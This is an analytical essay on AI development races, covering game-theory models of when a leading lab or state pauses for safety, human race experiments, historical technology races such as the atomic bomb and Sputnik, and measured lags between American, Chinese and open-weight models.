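Information about rivals' progress also raises the risk, a result that *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. A team has a new reason to cut safety work if it learns that a rival is close behind. If it learns instead that it is far ahead, it can be more careful, but that extra care may not make up for the added danger in close races.

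None of this helps the follower to win. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, because it can give up exactly as much safety as it needs to stay in front. A reckless follower only makes the winner less careful. Bova and colleagues' proposed remedy, in which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits, doesn't change who wins either. If firms pledged half the prize to causes that they regarded as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the leader in the example could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.64 and still win.

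This result depends on the leader knowing exactly how close the follower is, on luck playing no part, and on the leader being willing to trade safety for speed. A leading company or government that refused to go below a certain safety standard could lose the race.

### When only the leader pauses

Roussel and colleagues' model of two states racing to superintelligence allows for luck and for a leader that refuses to compromise. Each state makes a single choice between racing and pausing. Here, pausing means taking every precaution, which slows a state down, but a state that pauses can still win.

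Besides the leader's lead in capability, Δ, and the uncertainty about who will win, σ, the model has three quantities:

- s is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1, the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe to each state, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.

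All the numbers are assumptions. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely about the danger. The example below takes σ = 0.1 and W = 1 from one of their illustrations and uses an arbitrary lead of Δ = 0.2.

If both states race or both pause, the follower's chance is still 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/σ)), or 12 per cent with these numbers. If only the leader pauses, its lead shrinks by 1 − s = 0.15, to 0.05, and the follower's chance becomes 1 / (1 + e^(0.05/0.1)), or 38 per cent. The pause uses up three quarters of the lead and roughly triples the follower's chance of winning, but the leader is still more likely to win.

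The leader may accept a lower chance of winning to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, so C = 2, and that the follower races. If the leader races too, it wins 88 per cent of the time, but there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Its expected payoff is 0.88 × 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.45. If it pauses, it wins only 62 per cent of the time, but a catastrophe can happen only if the follower wins, so the chance of one falls to 0.38 × 0.15, or just under 6 per cent. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.51, so it pauses.

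The follower races. If it paused as well, it would have a 12 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.12, whereas racing against a paused leader is worth 0.21. This is an equilibrium because neither state can do better by changing its choice alone.

The same outcome is the equilibrium for any cost of catastrophe between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause, which returns the follower's chance to 12 per cent in either case. A moderate fear of catastrophe therefore helps the follower, because it stops only the leader.

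The range changes with the size of the lead.

| Lead (Δ) | Follower's chance if both make the same choice | Follower's chance if only the leader pauses | Cost of catastrophe at which only the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 62% | None |
| 0.15 | 18% | 50% | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 18% | Up to 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 8% | Up to 4.1 |

With a lead of 0.1, pausing alone would make the follower the favourite, so if both states judge the cost of catastrophe alike, the leader will not pause alone whatever that cost is. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can easily pause, but this raises the follower's chance of winning by only 6 percentage points. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and both states agree on its cost, the formulas cap the follower's chance at 54 per cent in any equilibrium where the leader knowingly pauses alone.

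The assumption that the two states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be is a strong one. If the leader thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good, and the follower thinks the two are about equal, the leader pauses and the follower races. With Δ = 0.2, the leader only has to put this ratio above 1.4 and the follower below 3.6. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is could therefore produce this outcome far more easily than shared, moderate worry. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief to future work.

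The model also uses the same number, 0.15, for the risk of racing and for the capability lost by pausing. There is no reason why these should be equal. A few weeks of testing might remove most of the risk, or a year's delay might remove hardly any.

A more serious limitation is that each state chooses only once. A real leader that paused could watch the follower approach and resume before being overtaken.

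### When the leader waits for its rival

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a race in which the leader can do that. The two firms can change their speed at any moment, to anything from zero to a fixed maximum. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could not start again.

A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions' readiness. It rises at a constant rate, more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If that firm stops developing, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

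In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The firm in front may go some distance above the safety threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival has caught up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does.

In one of their examples, the safety threshold rises at half of the maximum speed. The leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader moves at half speed and the follower at full speed, so the follower catches up at a capability of 0.30. They move together from then on, so the leader loses its lead by being cautious, but the follower doesn't overtake it.

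The leader accepts this because its lead is worth fairly little compared with avoiding a disaster. In the example, being 0.10 ahead brings about 10 per cent more profit than being level at the same capability. The follower doesn't want to overtake the leader because it would then be the one causing the risk, and the leader would start racing too.

The leader will slow down only if it also believes that the follower will slow down once it has caught up. If the leader expects the follower to race forever, its payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down until the follower draws level and then racing, and 0.3448 from racing immediately. This difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race.

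Whether firms can sustain pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, they cannot. When it is moderate, pacing and racing can both be equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but universal racing is not. Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing. But if safety starts too far behind, the leader races forever because waiting would take too long.

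This model has no finish line, so it doesn't directly give the follower's chance of reaching AGI first. But suppose AGI is a fixed level of capability. The leader would reach it first unless the follower had caught up by then. If it had, the two firms would arrive together, and small accidents would decide which was first. The follower would then have roughly an even chance, which is better than the 38 per cent it had against a pausing leader in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

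A follower could improve on a tie by racing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only after a fixed delay. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half speed, a firm that secretly goes at full speed gains three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. At moderate levels of danger, pacing breaks down if the delay is too long. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

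A cautious leader that pauses may be overtaken or may only lose its lead, depending on how soon it notices a follower catching up and how quickly it can resume work. American laboratories watch one another's public models closely and could restart a training run that they had stopped. A government would find it harder to track a secret programme in another country.

### What people do in experimental races

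All these models assume that players calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race between two companies. Participants recruited online played in pairs, and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, for example 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe.

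The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

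Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at 90 per cent as at 60 per cent.

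The finding in the paper's title comes from unplanned analyses of 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113).

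Even the direction of the effect depended on what the player had just done. If the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates together imply that the player was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when ahead. These data therefore don't support the general claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

The weak result is surprising because the rules gave followers a good reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could take the higher payment for Unsafe without risk, while a player who was sure to win could lose the whole prize by choosing it. If people had responded mainly to these incentives, race position should have had a large effect.

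The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so nearly doubled, and this was significant in both versions. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that this doesn't prove one player's move caused the other's, because both moves depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. But if people do tend to respond to caution with caution, a leader that slows down loses less than the model of Roussel and colleagues implies, since a follower in that model may race precisely because the leader has paused.

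Other experiments have measured how hard players try when they are ahead or behind. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a multi-stage patent race in which theory predicts that the leader invests more than the follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close. Wider gaps did not leave one player racing alone either, and followers kept going when theory predicted they would ease off.

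A more recent experiment is much less encouraging for followers. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races to 16 points. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy 1 point, or buy 2 points for four times the price. If both players invested, each received an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research. Theory predicts that a follower who starts two or more points behind will give up at once.

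The followers did not give up entirely, but they invested less than the leaders, and players who were tied invested the most. Players who started two or four points ahead won or shared the prize about 95 per cent of the time. Luck played no part in this race, so a follower could catch up only by investing more than the leader, and could not gamble on a project that was unlikely to succeed. The experiment therefore shows how safe a lead is when progress is predictable, which is the situation a follower tries to escape by gambling.

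Tournament experiments give more direct evidence that people gamble when they expect to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han cite studies in which participants often took more risk when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took a larger share of the prize. Other studies they cite found that risk-taking also depends on the rules of the contest and on whether a person won or lost before. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues on a different kind of race, in which stronger competition made tied players invest more and players who were behind invest less.

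### From games to laboratories and states

The people in these experiments played for small sums. Kassab and Xie's participants earned an average of 29.48 Canadian dollars for about two hours, including 10 dollars for turning up. None of them answered to investors, employees or voters. An AI laboratory makes decisions through managers, boards and safety teams, who may disagree. A government has the same kinds of internal division and also faces elections.

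The players in the two recent experiments also knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were. AI developers don't know this about one another, and Liu's follower needs to know it to decide when to take its long-shot gamble. A laboratory that is behind but thinks it is level may play safe when it should gamble, and a leader that wrongly thinks it is behind may lose its lead by taking unnecessary risks.

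The unsafe choices in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment put only the player who made them at risk, much as a company that releases a faulty product loses its own customers. The experiment doesn't model a catastrophe that would also destroy the company's rivals. People might be more careful if their recklessness could ruin somebody else, or less careful if they expected the other player to ruin them both anyway.

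The experiments are therefore more useful for testing assumptions than for predicting who will reach AGI first. Followers in Zizzo's and in Kassab and Xie's races kept investing, which is evidence against the assumption that a follower quits as soon as it is clearly behind. The experiments only weakly support the idea that followers cut safety work more than leaders do.

The case for gambling on research has a firmer basis in theory than the case for a follower overtaking a cautious leader, because it requires only that a follower cares more about winning than about how badly it loses. For a follower to overtake a cautious leader, the leader must be unwilling to match the follower's risks, and the follower must be close enough to use the time the leader spends on safety. The leader must also either fail to notice the follower in time or refuse to resume development when it does.

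## Past technology races that the early leader lost

Past technology races had real stakes, which laboratory experiments lack. Studies of whole industries are a better guide to how often leaders lose than famous upsets are.

### Whether leaders or followers innovate more

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) examined which companies innovated in the disk drive industry, where the company with the highest storage density could take customers from all the others. After controlling for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and the turnover of firms, Lerner found that companies that trailed the leader innovated more. The effect was weaker when companies made drives for their own use or when many newcomers were entering, as we would expect if rivalry was the cause.

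*Is AI like disk drives* uses market share to explain why a follower may have a stronger incentive to innovate than the leader. Suppose the company with the best drive has 60 per cent of the market and each of its four rivals has 10 per cent. If the leader makes a better drive, it keeps its 60 per cent, while a rival that makes one goes from 10 to 60. But if the leader expects a rival to make the better drive unless it does so first, innovating is worth 50 points of market share to the leader too, because it would otherwise fall to 10 per cent. The follower therefore has the stronger incentive only if the leader thinks that no rival is about to succeed.

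Lerner's pattern may also have a simpler cause in the timing of product releases. A company that has just set a record has to start work on its next drive, while its rivals may be about to finish theirs. Leaders would therefore innovate less in the following year even if no company cared about its position. AI laboratories could show the same pattern, since the laboratory with the newest model often holds the record and is unlikely to release another model a month later.

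Igami, an economist at Yale, studied disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and found that established companies innovated later than new entrants, despite having much lower costs. Igami estimated that at least 51 per cent of the delay came from the established companies' reluctance to take sales from their own products. This reluctance is probably weaker in AI, because a company can put a new model into an existing subscription without losing the customer.

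According to *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (2010), the most successful established companies worked hard on the new components that their main customers needed, and so ignored a series of new markets. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* uses data from 1977 to 1997 to test a model in which leaders keep their position in mature generations of a product. In that model, small firms sell their own innovations when they open a new generation or improve a young one, and otherwise license them to others. A follower's best opportunity therefore comes when one generation replaces another. The evidence from disk drives suggests that the leader in AI is fairly safe if AGI is an improved version of today's language models. If AGI needs a different design, the leader may be too busy serving its customers to find it.

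Evidence from the mainframe computer industry favours the leader. Khanna and Iansiti (1997), in *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D*, collected detailed data at every mainframe manufacturer in the world. They found that companies with larger market shares or more resources set more ambitious targets for each stage of development. A dominant company may aim higher because it needs a much better machine to justify replacing its current one. However, the finding is about targets rather than results, and a company that aims high may finish late.

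In a 2013 conference draft, *An empirical study of technological leadership and persistence in product innovation*, Fontana, Moriniello and Vezzulli studied 1,818 products that 265 firms sold between 1990 and 1999 for connecting computers in an office or university. They estimated how much each technical feature added to a product's price, and used these estimates to calculate how far each firm was from the technological frontier. The closer a firm was to the frontier, the more likely it was to release another product in the next period. Leaders could also enter related markets with complex products, while followers had to start with cheap ones.

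Fontana and colleagues counted new products, including variants of old ones, so the leaders in their study may have released many products without making the next big advance. The followers in Lerner's study may have innovated often without overtaking anyone. Researchers have also drawn different conclusions from Khanna's earlier work on mainframes. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites it as evidence that firms behind try to catch up, while Fontana and colleagues cite it as evidence that firms race when they compete at the frontier. Both could be true of a follower that is only slightly behind.

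### Pioneers and early leaders

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) investigated what happened to the first company to sell each new kind of product. Earlier studies had put these pioneers' market share at about 30 per cent. But the main databases covered only companies that had survived, and relied on the companies' own accounts of when they had entered the market. In one database, 52 per cent of businesses called themselves pioneers.

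Golder and Tellis looked instead for articles and books written while each market was forming and found usable information in 450 articles and 125 books. They covered 50 product categories, from dishwashers to diet cola, and could analyse the pioneer's performance in 36 of them. They compared these pioneers with "early leaders", the companies that had the largest market share when sales first began to grow quickly.

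| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Had left the market | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, though the average was five years in categories that began after the Second World War. The choice of products does not explain the pioneers' poor record. Golder and Tellis deliberately included seven categories with famous pioneers, and only two of those seven pioneers still led. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) called the reported failure rate too high, because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. A profitable sale would matter to a pioneer's investors, but the pioneer would still have lost its lead.

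The comparison is partly unfair to pioneers, since an early leader has by definition survived the period in which many pioneers fail. Still, it matters a lot which group today's AI leaders resemble. Golder and Tellis attribute early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. Companies that spend billions of dollars on AI and already have a mass market look more like early leaders than pioneers, which is a point in their favour.

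The study also distinguishes the first to build a product from the first to sell it. The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, widely regarded as the first working mainframe computer. Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951. IBM entered the market in 1953 and dominated it by 1955. But in 29 of the 36 categories, Golder and Tellis list the same organization as the first to build and the first to sell. The true number may be lower, because a company that built a product without publicizing it would have left little evidence for historians to find.

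### Several people making the same discovery

The first person to discover something may not be the only one able to discover it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Merton (1961) argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle such multiples, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings were unknown when he died, but other scientists made the same discoveries. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly discovered the pattern of multiple discovery over the previous century and a half.

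We can't tell from a list of 150 cases how often people make the same discovery independently, because there is no matching list of discoveries that only one person could have made. The list also leaves out rivals who were close but stopped when they heard that somebody else had succeeded. Independent discoveries can be years apart, and a rival who would have needed another ten years was no threat to the leader.

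Merton's argument is therefore good evidence that AGI does not depend on one particular genius or laboratory, but much weaker evidence that the second laboratory would be only weeks behind the first.

### The atomic bomb

German scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb, in December 1938. By the autumn of 1939 the German army was running a uranium project. Germany was ahead, judged by the date of the first military programme.

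Britain was ahead in working out how to build an atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. In July 1941 the British government's MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

Britain shared these findings with the United States, whose own programme had been moving slowly. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a dwindling asset. The Americans spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945. Britain, which was short of money and labour and within range of German bombers, did not test one until October 1952.

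Two of the five reasons for doubting a leader played a part. First, the Americans acquired Britain's knowledge, which Britain gave them voluntarily. Second, they did not know which method would produce enough material for a bomb, so they tried several ways of separating uranium-235 and also built reactors to make plutonium. German physicists, by contrast, relied on scarce heavy water for their reactor experiments because measurements with impure graphite had made graphite look unsuitable. Historians disagree about how much that mistake mattered, since by 1942 the German authorities had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

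However, the United States overtook Britain mainly because it had far more money and industry. That makes it a poor precedent for today's followers in AI, because the leading American laboratories have the most compute and so are more like the United States of 1942 than like Britain.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. It was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, made with the help of spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the original at Los Alamos. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this information. A Soviet test of a lighter, more powerful design in 1951 supports his estimate, although by then Soviet scientists had learned from building the copy.

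On Holloway's dates, the Soviet Union would have been about six or seven years behind without espionage. Espionage therefore cut the American lead by roughly a third but did not change who was first. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to find its own uranium and make its own plutonium.

### The first satellite

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, less than four months later.

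It is hard to say who was leading the race to launch the first satellite. The Soviet R-7 rocket was far more powerful than any American rocket because it was built to carry a heavy nuclear warhead, so the leader won if the measure is how much weight a rocket could lift. But the United States could probably have launched a small satellite a year before Sputnik. In September 1956, the US Army's Jupiter-C rocket reached a height of about 1,100 kilometres with a dummy final stage. A version of the same rocket with a live final stage later launched Explorer 1.

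The army had orders not to put anything into orbit. In 1955 the government had chosen the navy's Vanguard rocket to launch a satellite instead, which had weaker links to weapons. President Eisenhower's administration wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to establish that satellites were allowed to pass over other countries, which would later protect American spy satellites. It saw little value in being first and was surprised by how strongly the public disagreed. Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the pad in December 1957.

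The Soviet team was in more of a hurry. Sergei Korolev, its chief designer, had planned a satellite weighing more than a tonne and full of scientific instruments. When the instruments fell behind schedule, he launched an 84-kilogram sphere containing little more than a radio transmitter instead, partly because he feared that the Americans were about to launch. The large satellite did not reach orbit until May 1958, so Korolev would probably have come second if he had waited for it.

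Of the five reasons, the leader's caution fits this case best, although the Americans were cautious for diplomatic reasons rather than from fear of an accident. Korolev also gained by aiming for the simplest object that would count as a satellite. A laboratory could similarly try to reach AGI first by focusing only on the abilities included in the definition people were using.

### Google and ChatGPT

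In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not open either to the general public at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google did not open its own chatbot, Bard, to the public until March 2023.

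Google had led in published research and had a capable chatbot first, but it was not clearly ahead on every measure, because OpenAI had been selling access to its GPT-3 model since 2020. Meta also released a chatbot before OpenAI did, putting BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, with much less success. In Golder and Tellis's terms, OpenAI looks more like an early leader than a pioneer.

Two of the five reasons explain much of the change. Google published its method, so OpenAI could use it without stealing anything. Google was also cautious about releasing systems that made false or offensive statements, and its executives said it had more reputation to lose than a small company. It also had a commercial reason to hesitate, because a chatbot that answers questions directly might reduce the number of searches, and Google earned most of its income from advertising. Igami found the same commercial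 reluctance among disk drive makers, and outsiders can't easily distinguish it from concern about safety.

Google lost the race to release a popular chatbot but could still build one, and by March 2025 it held the record on Epoch AI's index. Google probably had fewer customers and less feedback for a few months because of the delay, but there is little sign that it held back Google's later models for long.

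### The telephone: an early leader that won

Some early leaders keep their lead. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Bell's company began selling telephones in 1877, and its successor, AT&T, was still the market leader at the time of Golder and Tellis's study.

Bell's company faced a much larger rival in Western Union, which ran the telegraph network and had also entered the telephone business. Bell came to dominate only after the two companies settled a patent dispute. It kept its lead because it had patent rights that Western Union could not ignore, and even then the settlement required it to pay Western Union 20 per cent of its revenues for 17 years. An AI leader has no patent that would stop every other company and country from building AGI.

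Golder and Tellis found three other pioneers that still led their markets, but they regard only Crisco vegetable shortening as a clear case of success from being first. Coca-Cola, another of the three, originally contained cocaine, which probably did as much as being first to bring customers back.

### From past races to the race for AGI

Three of these four races are upsets because we looked for upsets, so we can't use them to estimate how often leaders lose. Even if we had drawn the four at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for how often leaders lose would run from 19 to 99 per cent. The 36 pioneers give a narrower interval of 3 to 26 per cent for the share of pioneers that still lead, provided that other products resemble the ones in the study.

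Whether an early leader lost also depends on when the race is said to have started. Britain was an early leader that lost if the race for the atomic bomb began in 1941, but if it began in 1943, the early leader was the United States, which won. Someone arguing that leads are fragile can usually find a date early enough that the eventual winner was not yet ahead.

Chance hardly appears in these accounts, but it may still have mattered. When a follower wins, historians look for a cause, and they can always find something the leader did wrong. If the winner had simply been lucky, the history would probably read much the same. The cases are therefore evidence that caution and copying can change who wins, but weaker evidence that luck cannot.

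Product markets go on for decades, while a race to AGI ends when somebody reaches it. The median pioneer in Golder and Tellis's post-war categories led for five years. If pioneers had lost their leads at a steady rate, with half of the remaining leaders falling behind every five years, a pioneer would have an 87 per cent chance of still leading after one year but only a 6 per cent chance after twenty. A pioneer would therefore be a strong favourite in a race due to finish next year, even though most pioneers eventually lose their lead.

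AI laboratories have held their leads for much less time than that, but the United States has stayed ahead of other countries. The poor record of pioneers should therefore worry the leading laboratory more than the leading country, unless AGI is still decades away.

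## How large AI leads are, how fast methods spread and what pauses cost

The leading laboratory changes more often than the leading country, so a delay that would make a laboratory lose first place might hardly affect its country's lead.

### How often the lead changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using Epoch's data, that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026 and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

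These figures count models, so when o3-pro replaced o3 as the record holder, the count went up by one even though both are OpenAI models. The record moved from one laboratory to another far less often, five times between September 2024 and September 2026.

The index has to compare models that have no useful benchmark in common. Epoch AI notes that the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it can no longer distinguish between them. Suppose every 2026 model gets nearly full marks on an old mathematics test, and GPT-4 gets almost nothing on a new one. Neither test can measure the gap between GPT-4 and the 2026 models. But models released in between get some questions right on both tests, which shows how much harder the new one is. Epoch links many benchmarks this way and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

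GPT-4 scores 126 on this scale, and ProPakistani reports 161 for Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that took the record in June 2026. That is a rise of 35 points, or about two points for each of the 17 changes of leader. Two points is well within the margin of error, so some of the changes may not have been real. With a slightly different set of benchmarks, the old leader might have stayed in front.

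Even so, a laboratory can lose the lead for a long time and get it back. Anthropic led in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had taken the lead by that September, and Anthropic did not regain it for 21 months.

### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Chinese models have lagged behind American ones by an average of seven months, but Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

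Epoch's figure of four months for 2026 measures a different gap, the one between open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this gap is not the same as the one between Chinese and American models, because Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, as three months, so on this measure open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind.

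The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found the opposite for hacking skills. Its testers gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. They then matched each model to an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

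The testers also had the models attack simulated company networks. Breaking fully into one of these requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure rests on weaker evidence, because AISI has only a few simulated networks.

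| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch's index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed models, Epoch's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, AISI's cyber tests | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, AISI's cyber tests | Models of 2026 up to GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

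Newspapers more often report the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15 per cent over the year before May 2026, 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is consistent with the downward trend in Bloomberg's.

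Reports in late November instead suggested that China's lag was growing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, which is 28 per cent lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the apparent change comes from the new tests.

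A lead measured as a percentage depends heavily on how hard the test is. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most produced one that fully worked. The models were almost equally able on that test but differed in price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) gives the cost as $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

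Kimi K3 also shows how quickly a ranking goes out of date. Artificial Analysis ranked it third shortly after its release in July 2026, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that it was ninth by September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models by then. Because one company can hold several places in a ranking of models, Moonshot probably fell only from third to fifth among companies.

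A follower looks closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, then appears to fall back until its next release. Claims that China has caught up tend to come just after a release. Chinese models narrowed the gap on cyber tasks, and on Bloomberg's measure up to June. GLM-5.2 topped one ranking of models on coding tasks that they plan and carry out themselves. But no Chinese model has led on Epoch's index, and after the autumn it is no longer clear that the overall gap is narrowing.

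### Why public models may give the wrong gap

All these figures compare release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs as soon as they can. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months, the writer's personal estimate, to the American lead, which would widen the seven-month gap to nine months.

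Benchmarks can also overstate how capable followers' models are. A model that has learned from another model's answers may do well on familiar tests and worse on everything else. But AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from those models.

A bigger problem is that a lag can be measured only for capabilities that the follower has already matched. GLM-5.2 matched a February model in June, a lag of four months. But in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat them. The Decoder reports that in an early test, a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American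 models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. So the lag measured in June did not mean that followers would match the April models by August.

### How methods spread

Followers stay within months of the leader partly because laboratories learn one another's methods. They have several ways of doing so without stealing anything.

Published research helps everyone, including the leader. OpenAI learned of the transformer from a Google paper, and DeepSeek has published its own techniques for saving memory and simplifying training. American laboratories read DeepSeek's work too, and they can study a model directly when it is open.

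Methods also spread when researchers change jobs and talk to one another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites people who left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. But such returns are unusual. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

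Laboratories also buy from the same suppliers. ChinaTalk describes a market where the leading laboratories pay a high price for the newest specialised training data and practice tasks, and others can buy much of the same material months later for far less. The free data are largely the same too, since American and Chinese laboratories both train their models on a mostly Western internet.

Finally, a laboratory can work out a method once it knows that the method exists. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was far ahead of its competitors at a contest in 2020. Within about seven months, a small team of academics who knew only the outline of its design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, using roughly half the computation by Epoch's estimate. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80 per cent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90.

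Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one runner has shown that it is possible, others train for it in earnest.

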